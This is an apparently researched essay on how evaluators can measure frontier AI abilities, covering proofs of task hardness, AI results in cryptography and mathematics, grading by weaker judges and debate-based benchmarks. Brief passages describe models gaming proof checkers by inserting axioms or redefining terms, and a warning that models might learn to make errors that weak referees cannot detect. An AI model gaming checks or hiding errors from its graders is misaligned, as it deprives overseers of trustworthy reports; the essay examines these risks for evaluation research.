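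For that, evaluators have to rely on the kind of evidence cryptographers use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That trust can fail. The companies wrote this after researchers at both, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses that had always been there in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards that the US standards agency NIST has chosen to resist quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that, in separate research, unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of those standards but poses no practical risk today.

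The next model may therefore be able to solve a planted problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Those failures were mostly by people and weaker programs, but the evaluator needs to know what a stronger solver can do.

Planting also works only for some capabilities. An evaluator can test a model's ability to find security flaws by hiding one in a large program. The evaluator does not need that ability, because it already knows where the flaw is. However, an artificial flaw may be easier to spot than a natural one. An evaluator cannot use the same method to test whether a model can design a new biological weapon, because it would first need a working design.

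## Can anyone prove that a task is hard?

Decades of failed attempts to solve a puzzle are evidence that it is hard, but an evaluator would prefer a proof that no program can answer it. No such proof can exist for a single yes-or-no question, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. This is true even of open problems in mathematics, where nobody yet knows which of the two programs is right.

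A program can pass an exam of any length if it contains a table of the answers. An evaluator who calls a question hard must therefore add a condition, such as a limit on the program's length or running time, or a requirement that it answer a family of questions too large for any table. Complexity theorists usually choose an infinite family, but their proofs don't show that any particular question in it is hard.

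### The hardness of one question

Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, found a way to define the hardness of an individual question. They let a program answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and define the instance complexity of a question as the length of the shortest program that

1. never gives a wrong answer to any question in the family,
2. finishes within a fixed time limit on every question, and
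3. gives an answer other than "don't know" to this one.

The first condition excludes the program that always prints "yes". It still allows a look-up program, which stores one question with its answer and replies "don't know" to everything else. Such a program is about as long as the question, or shorter if the question can be compressed. Ko and colleagues call a question intrinsically hard if no allowed program is much shorter than the look-up program.

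Long questions can be easy by this measure. Suppose a satisfiability formula has thousands of clauses, and two of them are "*a*" and "not *a*". A short program can look for such a pair, answer "no" if it finds one, and otherwise answer "don't know". But *The Instance Complexity Conjecture* proves that if P ≠ NP, every natural NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as everything in NP) has infinitely many intrinsically hard questions.

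Short solutions are easy for a weaker evaluator to check, but they also limit how hard a question can be, as measured by instance complexity. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (2025) restates a result that the instance complexity of a question with the answer "yes" is at most about the length of its shortest proof. For example, a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses of three variables takes about 130,000 bits to write down, but a solution takes only 1,000. A program can store the solution, answer "yes" to any formula that the solution makes true, and answer "don't know" to the rest.

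Instance complexity is little help in proving that a task is hard for a large model. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each is a program of 1.6 trillion bits. A question as long as a 500-page book has about 8 million bits, so the model has room for about 200,000 such questions with their answers. For any question a person could read, some program of that size can answer it by storing the answer. An evaluator can argue that the model's training never supplied the answer, but instance complexity doesn't measure what a model was trained on.

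### Why proofs of hardness are rare

To prove that a question is intrinsically hard, an evaluator would also need to know how far it can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million ones, but most strings have no program that short. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits and fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, so the chance that one of those programs prints a string made by 1,000 coin tosses is less than one in a million.

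Proving that one particular string has no short program is much harder. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, recalls a course at Columbia University in the early 1960s where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They understood that a long, unsuccessful search for a shorter program didn't prove that none existed, but they couldn't even sketch a proof that would.

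Chaitin later found out why. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, give a brief version of the argument:

1. Choose a system of axioms in which a computer can check proofs, and a large number *L*.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order. It stops at the first one that proves, for some string *x*, that no program of *L* bits or fewer prints *x*. It then prints *x*.
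3. This program consists of a fixed search routine and the number *L*. Writing *L* takes only about log₂ *L* bits, which is 30 bits if *L* is a billion. The whole program is therefore much shorter than *L* bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *L* bits would print a string that supposedly has no such program. So if the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds.

For most natural choices of axioms and programming language, *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts the limit on provable complexity at 100,000 bits or less. Someone who tosses a coin a million times will almost certainly get a string more complex than that, but cannot prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics. If a string does have a short program, however, anyone with that program can prove it by running the program and checking the output. Similarly, one success is enough to show that a model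 can do a task, but no number of failures proves that it can't.

Chaitin's theorem covers programs with unlimited running time. If programs must finish within a fixed number of steps, an evaluator can in principle run every short program up to that limit. But there are about 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is too many to run in practice, so a useful proof would have to avoid trying them all.

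Mathematicians can prove that a task is hard mainly for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, an algorithm that reads two lists of *n* bits once, from start to finish, needs an amount of memory almost proportional to *n* to decide whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. An ordinary computer can store the lists or read them again, so this result does not limit it much. For unrestricted algorithms, the big questions remain open, including P versus NP.

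In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a broad type of proof probably can't settle these questions. These proofs try to show that no small circuit (a network of logic gates) can compute a certain function. They do this by finding a property that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof "natural" if many random functions have the property and a computer can check for it reasonably quickly from a table of the function's outputs.

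Cryptographers believe that strong pseudorandom functions exist. Small circuits can compute these functions, but nobody without the secret key can tell their tables of values from random ones. A natural proof relies on a property that random functions often have and pseudorandom ones never do, so it would provide a way to tell them apart. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, then, no natural proof can show that a problem needs large circuits, and the hardness that cryptographers believe in blocks one of the main ways to prove that problems are hard. Other kinds of proof may still work.

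Even a proof that P ≠ NP might leave the evaluator in Heuristica, a world where some NP problems are hard in the worst case but random instances are easy. To rule that out, theorists would like to show that anyone who can solve random questions can also solve the hardest ones. One method is to turn a hard question into several random ones, all chosen before any is answered, and use their answers to solve the original. Bogdanov and Trevisan review evidence that, under standard assumptions, this method can't work for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP.

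### Problems with a proof of hardness

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. One such problem is to decide whether a program *p*, whose text is *n* bits long, answers "yes" within 2^*n* steps when its input is its own text. Running *p* for 2^*n* steps gives the answer.

Suppose a much faster program could do this. Reversing its answers gives a program *q* that answers "yes" exactly when *p* fails to answer "yes" in time. Suppose *q* is then given its own text. If it answers "yes", it has done so in time, so it should have answered "no". If it answers "no", it should have answered "yes". So no such program can exist. This rules out even a program that takes *n*^100 steps, because 2^*n* is larger than that once *n* reaches 1,000, and a programmer can make *q* that long by adding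 useless comments.

Problems like this would make poor tests. The evaluator has no general shortcut to the answer either. At *n* = 30, finding it by brute force takes about a billion steps, which a laptop or a model that is allowed to run code can do in seconds. At *n* = 100 it takes about 10³⁰ steps, so the evaluator can't check the model's answer. The evaluator could choose a program whose behaviour is obvious, but then the model could see the answer too.

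Hard questions of this kind are common. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan prove in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems* that almost every question in almost every exponential-time problem has close to the greatest possible instance complexity. It is more difficult to find questions that are hard to answer but easy to mark.

The theorem also implies little about problems of ordinary size. On an *n*-by-*n* chessboard, with no limit on the length of a game, the time needed to decide who can force a win provably grows exponentially with *n*. That proof doesn't establish a minimum time for the usual 8-by-8 board, on which computers have beaten the best human players for decades.

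### What cryptographers rely on

Cryptographers can't prove that their problems are hard, but they can prove that some problems are hard only if others are. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when it is mildly hard on average to compute a string's time-bounded description length, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a set number of steps. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm gets the description length wrong for at least a fraction 1/*p*(*n*) of strings of length *n*, where *p* is some fixed polynomial.

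The proof of one direction uses a function that takes a program and its length, and outputs that length and whatever the program prints. Someone who can reverse this function can find the shortest program for a given string by trying each length in turn, starting with the smallest. So if shortest programs are hard to find, the function is hard to reverse.

The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The generator and the seed together form a short description of the string, so an algorithm that measured description length correctly would distinguish it from a truly random string. The full proof must also deal with algorithms that are usually right but fail on exactly these strings.

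Description length is easy to estimate roughly because most strings can't be compressed much. An algorithm that guesses 1,000 bits for every 1,000-bit string will be within about 20 bits for all but roughly one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than such guesses on long strings.

Bogdanov and Trevisan also describe how some lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard on average as related problems are in the worst case. A cryptographer who picks such a problem at random therefore doesn't have to worry that most of them are easy. But nobody has proved that the worst cases are hard, so confidence still depends on a long record of failed attacks.

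Like any other run of failures, 10,000 working years of expert effort without a solution can't rule out that another 10,000 would very probably succeed. That much further work could once have taken decades, but AI models may be able to do the equivalent much sooner. The record is even weaker evidence of difficulty if the attempts aren't independent or if the new attackers are better than the old ones.

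### The seeds of the elliptic curves

The assumption of independence can fail badly, as a mystery about a US standard shows. In 2000, the standards agency NIST published elliptic curves for digital signatures, along with the 160-bit "seeds" that produced them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness, or backdoor.

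Human searchers had a clue about how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were made. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them from a message like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He would have put the message through a hash function, which scrambles text into a string of fixed length. In 2023, Valsorda offered a reward for finding the original sentences in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, and described the search as a password-cracking challenge. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* announced an organised search that used the same clue.

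According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the sentence theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with a separate program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed of the widely used curve P-256, for example, is the 1,842nd 20-byte block that the generator produces when started from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

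The seed looked like 160 random bits, but a short program can recover it from 30 bits for the time and 11 for the block number. Liu and Pass study this kind of hidden short description. Anyone who had guessed the method could have found it by brute force. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and all the prime-curve seeds that Valsorda lists are within the first 7,026 blocks. A computer generating a billion bytes a second could produce every candidate in about two and a half hours.

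So the searchers failed because they were looking for the wrong thing. Testing a million more sentences would have made the record of failures longer without making a solution any less likely. An evaluator who has seen a hundred teams fail at a task should ask how many different approaches they tried.

The discovery makes a backdoor less plausible, and it did not break the curves. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom. The best-known hypothetical backdoor would have needed about 70. No one has yet explained why the method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

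Finding the origin of the seeds was also a different problem from breaking the curves. Both had been unsolved for decades, but only a few enthusiasts had looked for a source sentence, while professional cryptographers had spent more than 25 years trying many different ways to find weaknesses in the curves.

### Has AI weakened the record?

AI has also found weaknesses that professionals had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two results that its researchers had obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a remaining candidate in the third round of a NIST competition. Anthropic reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. If breaking a scheme was supposed to take 2^128 steps, this would reduce it to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

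The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, Claude made attacks on one such version 200 to 800 times faster. Each result cost about $100,000, and the HAWK attack took 60 hours. Neither result affected any system in use.

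Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from this work in which a researcher complained that models tended to think the problem was impossible and "so they don't try". An evaluator who stopped there would have recorded a failure on a problem the model had not seriously attempted. A long record of human failure can cause more failures of this kind, because a model may have learned from it that further work is pointless.

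Since then, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed have shown that cryptography in everyday use was also at risk. AI has therefore weakened some specific assumptions that cryptographers relied on, but it has not shown that one-way functions don't exist, because breaking one candidate doesn't break the others.

### Why hard puzzles say little about dangerous tasks

Suppose an evaluator had a puzzle that certainly no model could solve. To show that no model could do a dangerous task either, the evaluator would need a reduction, which is an argument that anyone who can do the task can also solve the puzzle. This works for a few narrow tasks. For example, if AES is secure, a model that has only an encrypted file can't read it. But a real attacker may steal the key, guess a password or find a bug in the software. Valsorda attributes the renewed confidence in the NIST curves partly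 to safer ways of signing and to formally verified software, which protect against mistakes in how people use the curves.

No comparable argument shows that designing a biological weapon or planning an attack on a power grid is hard. Human specialists can already do some dangerous work without solving any problem that cryptographers consider hard. The setter of a puzzle can also enlarge it until every solver fails, whereas people who want a weapon can look for the easiest design that works.

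A model that recites a working weapon design from memory may be as dangerous as one that invents the design. Memorisation therefore matters here for a different reason than in an exam, where it hides what the model can work out for itself.

An evaluator also can't compare models with a puzzle that none of them can solve. A weak chatbot and the best current model would probably both fail to recover a random 256-bit AES key. To learn whether a model is close to a dangerous capability, an evaluator needs tasks that only some models can do and that require the same skills as the dangerous work.

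## Who can grade answers that the grader could not have produced?

An evaluator who has found suitable tasks still has to mark the answers. If a model solves a task but the evaluator doesn't recognise the solution, the evaluator will record a failure and may conclude that the task is beyond the model.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes an exchange from July 2026 in which Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed about the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, before someone found a counterexample. Claude answered that nobody had found one, but a mathematician had done so a couple of days earlier, using another Claude model. A judge that relied only on its training would have marked the correct answer wrong.

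### A judge that is worse than the model

Suppose an evaluator without an answer key grades a model's yes-or-no answers against those of a judge, which may be a person or another model. The judge is right 80% of the time, the tested model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%), so the tested model scores 74%. Even a perfect model would score only 80%, because it would disagree with the judge on every question the judge got wrong.

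The judge rejects 26% of the model's answers, and about 69% of the rejected answers are right. An evaluator who knows how accurate the judge is can easily correct the score. A model that is right a share *m* of the time scores 0.2 + 0.6*m*, so a score of 74% means that *m* is 90%.

But this correction fails if the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite research on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Different classifiers make very similar predictions, and a better one is mostly right wherever a worse one is right. If this pattern holds completely, the scores in the example change:

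| Model's true accuracy | Score if mistakes are independent | Score if the model is right whenever the judge is |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the last column, better models get lower scores. The model with 90% accuracy gets the correct score only by coincidence. The judge accepts all of that model's mistakes, because the judge makes the same ones, and rejects only right answers.

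Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for any set of yes-or-no classifiers that correctly answer every question the judge does. Real models don't fit this condition exactly, because a stronger model still misses some questions that a weaker judge gets right. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU's questions correctly, judged ten of the best models on that test, it scrambled their ranking without fully reversing it.

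A judge can also grade most answers correctly and still be useless. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer will grade 90% of them correctly but never identify a mistake.

### What trusted labels can repair

An evaluator can correct a judge's overall score with a small number of trusted labels, which are marks known to be right. For example, the judge might mark 10,000 answers and experts a random 100 of them. The evaluator estimates the judge's average error from those 100 and adjusts the overall score by that amount. The corrected score is right on average, but its precision depends mainly on the 100 expert marks.

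Dorner and colleagues prove that using a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, however many answers the judge marks and whatever method is used to correct the score. They assume that every answer is either right or wrong, that experts mark a random sample, and that the corrected score must be right on average. They also assume that the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.

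The evaluator needs trusted labels to measure the judge's mistakes. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, measuring them takes almost as much work as measuring the model's directly. Using the judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most a fraction *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, and the theorem shows that *ρ*² is at most one half.

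A judge can come close to this limit. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and the judge rejects all the model's mistakes along with an equal number of right answers. The judge's marks are then also right 99% of the time, and using them saves almost half of the trusted labels. In the earlier example, the judge with independent mistakes saves about 17%. If the model is right whenever the judge is, the saving falls to about 1%.

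Experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, agreed with the theorem. When judges accepted or rejected answers, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem also applies to human judges, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers to estimate the score. An evaluator who already knew these rates might need fewer new labels. But a judge's bias can vary greatly between models, so rates measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one.

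The limit is much less strict when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, each trusted label used with the judge could replace up to 20 used without it. A weaker evaluator should therefore look for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### Answers that are easy to check

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but is easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using polynomials, which are sums of products of the coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same place.

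In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule. It turns the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last coordinate is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check the rest.

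Finding the map was much harder. As Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. A typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force.

Alpöge announced the result in a casual social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Others needed only the formula to check it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others published computer-checked versions on the day of the announcement.

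Most mathematical results are longer than this one, but software can also check long proofs written in Lean. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker designed to withstand cheating. The evaluator supplies the statement to prove. The checker confirms that the model proved exactly that statement, using only standard axioms, and rechecks every step. A model therefore can't pass by adding the conclusion as an axiom or by redefining a term to make the statement trivial.

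The evaluator still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original question. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems. One of these problems uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while the question remains open under a third. Lean can check each proof, but a mathematician has to decide which meaning Erdős intended.

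Proofs in ordinary language need more checking. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI published in October 2026 came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, three proofs from the whole collection had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

Software is often easy to test, but a few tests don't prove that a program always works. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found tests that rejected correct programs and others that accepted incomplete ones. Checking is more reliable when every output can be verified. For example, an evaluator can check the answers of a program that factors large numbers by multiplying the factors it returns.

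### Tests made from unsolved problems

Evaluators can set problems that nobody has solved if the answers are easy to check. The solution to each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems is something hard to find that a computer can check, such as a mathematical object or an algorithm. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, every problem has its own checking program, called a verifier, which Epoch AI tests on similar problems with known solutions.

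One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 1s and −1s, with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, but checking one takes only about 149 million comparisons, which a laptop can do quickly. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to Claude and three people.

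People who have failed to solve a problem can often recognise a solution. Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture in 2019 and tried several times to prove it. It became the first problem in this collection that AI solved. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian planned to write up the solution for publication.

Each success on this benchmark is strong evidence of ability, because there was no published solution to copy. Epoch AI retires a problem once AI solves it, since later models may have learned the solution.

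A failure is much harder to interpret, because the problem may have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the original 49 problems are unsolvable, which would be 13% to 50% of the 39 that AI had not solved by autumn 2026. As with wrong answer keys, this share rises as models improve.

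The verifier may also miss a correct solution. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. Epoch AI also runs each model only four times per problem. Even if a problem is solvable and the verifier works, four failures leave a 95% upper limit of 53% on the model's success rate.

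*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids part of this difficulty by letting models either prove or disprove each statement. This mattered for a problem about colouring the points of a network so that no two joined points share a colour. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi had asked whether a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very close to needing only two. They suspected that such networks existed, however strictly "very close" was defined. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are always enough under a strict enough definition. If the test had asked for an example of such a network, every model would have failed.

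Failure on this test still does not prove inability. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three conjectures besides the two from the main test, but it solved two of those three in only one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the others. Some of those conjectures may be beyond it, but others may be too laborious to prove in Lean, or impossible to settle with Lean's axioms.

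### When experts have to read the proof

Every problem in First Proof has a known but unpublished solution, yet experts have to mark the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard FAS.

For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 specialists, who reviewed 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution had at least two referees. A solution with a mistake could still pass if a referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could correct the mistake without another review.

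The referees often found that solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but the hardest ones too briefly. Some cited "standard arguments" for a key step, or papers that didn't contain the result they needed. A less skilled reader might have accepted these solutions. Experts could also recognise good work that they hadn't expected. One system impressed the referees by solving a problem about random processes with a different method from the human solution.

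The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems and introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which combines GPT-6 Astra with other models, solved nine for $1,888, so it must have solved at least two of the three that GPT-6 Astra failed alone. Leaving aside poor citations and writing, at least one system solved each problem, so this round set no upper limit on what the best systems could do together.

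First Proof has to repeat this work with new problems each round because it publishes the solutions. AI may also produce proofs faster than people can review them, as Tao warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

### Tasks without a quick check

An expert can follow the steps of a proof. Research judgement, such as choosing which question to study or which experiment to run, is much harder to check because the results may take years and a good choice can still fail through bad luck. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, is often much harder than proving them.

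Business decisions raise similar difficulties. *EuroExec* (2026) found that frontier models fell short of experts on the kinds of decisions European executives make. It concludes that human evaluation is the best way to judge this open-ended work, but warns that different evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. The one AI judge the study tested showed biases already known from other research.

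Epoch AI suggests relying on institutions that already judge human work. For example, an AI system could try to win a best-paper award at a conference or publish an article in a law review. Evaluators would not have to invent their own standards, and success would be impressive. But good papers often don't win awards, so failing to win one would be weak evidence of a model's limits.

For these tasks, the evaluator may also have no trusted labels to correct a weak judge. Dorner and colleagues assume that someone can provide the true mark for a sample of answers. If experts disagree about a research plan and nobody carries it out, there is no true mark to compare with their opinions. Rival models could criticise the plan, but the evaluator would still have to decide which criticisms were right. An expert who rejects an unfamiliar plan may have found a flaw in the model's judgement, or may have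 failed to see that the plan is better than any they would have chosen.

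## Can AI models set the hard tasks themselves?

An evaluator who can't judge a long proof as a whole may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. Some researchers have therefore built tests in which strong models write the questions and criticize one another's answers, while people or weaker models only decide whether a particular objection is right. A weaker evaluator would then not have to write hard questions or know the answers.

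### Four ways an ordinary test can fail

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, expect ordinary tests to stop measuring progress once at least one of four conditions holds:

1. People can't reliably write questions at the limit of what models can do.
2. Nobody has a trusted answer key. A model may propose an answer, but people can't verify it.
3. People can't judge a whole answer.
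4. People can't tell a difficult question from an ambiguous or badly posed one, so labels such as "hard" lose their meaning.

The fourth condition follows from the others, because a person usually has to solve a question, or come close, to tell whether it is hard or faulty.

Marro and colleagues argue that proof-checking software such as Lean doesn't remove the problem, because many tasks are hard to state formally, the formal statement may be wrong, and people who can't read a long computer-written proof must trust the AI that wrote it. The first two objections are sound, and the Erdős problem about "density" is an example of the second. The third is weaker, because the evaluator only has to trust the program that checks each step. In mathematics, the four conditions hold only partly so far. People can still pick out open problems that the best models mostly fail to solve, as *FrontierMath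 Erdős* showed, and software can check any solutions.

### An answer stands until a critic proves an error

Critique-resilient benchmarking, the method of Marro and colleagues, needs tasks in which a critic can point to an error and a referee can confirm it from a small part of the answer. The error might be an algebra mistake, a claim with a counterexample, or a program that fails a test case. A referee who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is valid can often check whether one line follows from the line before.

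Two models play each game:

1. The author writes a question along with its own answer.
2. The solver may attack both. If it shows that the author's answer is wrong or that the question is badly posed, the organisers discard the question.
3. Otherwise, the solver answers the question. If it gives up, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, and the solver wins, or names a specific error.
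5. The two models may debate the alleged error, with up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide, and the organisers drop the game if people can't settle it.

The second step stops authors from winning with impossible questions, which would defeat every solver, as the larger River Crossing puzzles did.

An answer therefore counts as "correct" if no critic has proved an error in it within the limits on checking. Marro and colleagues accept that future critics may prove errors in answers that count as correct today.

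The rules can also make solvers look more or less capable than they are. If the author calls a proof circular, and the referee finds that it isn't circular but leaves out a case, the author's objection fails and the solver wins with an answer the referee knows is wrong. This overstates the solver's ability. But the author can also win by showing that an answer skips too many steps for anyone to verify, even if the answer is right, which understates the solver's ability. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can't do something should worry more about this second error.

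### One scale for authors and solvers

Marro and colleagues turn the results into scores with a relative of item response theory. The probability that a solver succeeds is

Pr(success) = σ(*β* − *α* − *δ*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here *β* is the solver's strength, *α* is the author's strength, and *δ* is how much harder the question is than that author's usual questions. If *β* is 2 and *α* is 1, the solver has a 73% chance of solving a typical question from that author (*δ* = 0). If *δ* is 2, the chance falls to 27%.

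The fit estimates each question's difficulty from which models fail it, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard. But *α* also depends on how well the author recognises mistakes. If an author accepts a wrong answer to a very hard question it wrote, the fit underestimates the question's difficulty.

Only differences matter in this formula. Adding 3 to every *β* and every *α* leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so Marro and colleagues fix the average *β* at zero. If next year's models are all 3 units better at both answering and writing questions, but play only one another, they will get the same scores as this year's models.

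The published scores use a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A chess rating predicts how often one player will beat another, but it doesn't measure how close either is to perfect play.

### Eight models examine one another

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model had up to five attempts to write one valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The researchers kept 271 of the 352 questions and gave each one to the other seven models, for a total of 1,897 games.

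| Outcome | Games |
|---|---|
| The author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The author objected and lost | 25 |
| The author objected and won | 593 |
| The solver gave no answer | 78 |

Solvers won the games in the first two groups, which made up 65% of the games. In 98% of those wins, the only evidence that the answer was right was that the model that wrote the question did not object to it.

The trial took only about $2,300 of model use, including early experiments, and about 90 hours of work by human referees, who all had a master's degree or doctorate. By comparison, Epoch AI paid $7,500 for a single Tier 4 problem, though there is no evidence that the models' questions were as hard.

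Marro and colleagues tested the scores by repeatedly fitting them to four-fifths of the data and predicting the rest. The predictions were right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing that the solver would win. The ranking of solvers also correlated with the models' results in three mathematics competitions (0.82 to 0.85).

These correlations provide little evidence that the method can rank the leading models correctly, which is what evaluators need when ordinary tests saturate. The eight models fall into two groups with very different scores. On AIME 2025, one of the competitions, the four strongest models scored 89% to 96%, and the other four scored 6% to 20%. A method that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would still have an average correlation of 0.76.

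### How weak can the referee be?

Marro and colleagues also had each of the eight models replace the human referees. GPT-3.5, by far the weakest solver, ranked the solvers in the same order as the human referees did, as did GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the other five models swapped only one pair of neighbours in the ranking. This suggests that judging one objection takes much less skill than answering the question, which would help a weaker evaluator.

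But people decided only 44 disputes about answers, or about 2% of the games, so even a poor referee could hardly have changed the ranking.

The debates may also have made the referee's job easy. Judges were instructed to uphold the objection if the solver admitted a mistake. In one game that Marro and colleagues reproduce, the solver admitted during the debate that it had given a mathematical quantity the wrong name. GPT-3.5 mentioned the admission in its reasoning but still voted for the solver, while the other judges upheld the objection. If a weak referee can misjudge a dispute that the solver has conceded, it may do much worse when a skilled solver concedes nothing. Marro and colleagues warn that models might learn to make errors that such referees can't detect.

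### Questions that a computer can mark

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a game without referees, in which a model writes a short program and asks other models what it prints. A computer runs the program to find the right answer, and the model that wrote it supplies nine wrong ones.

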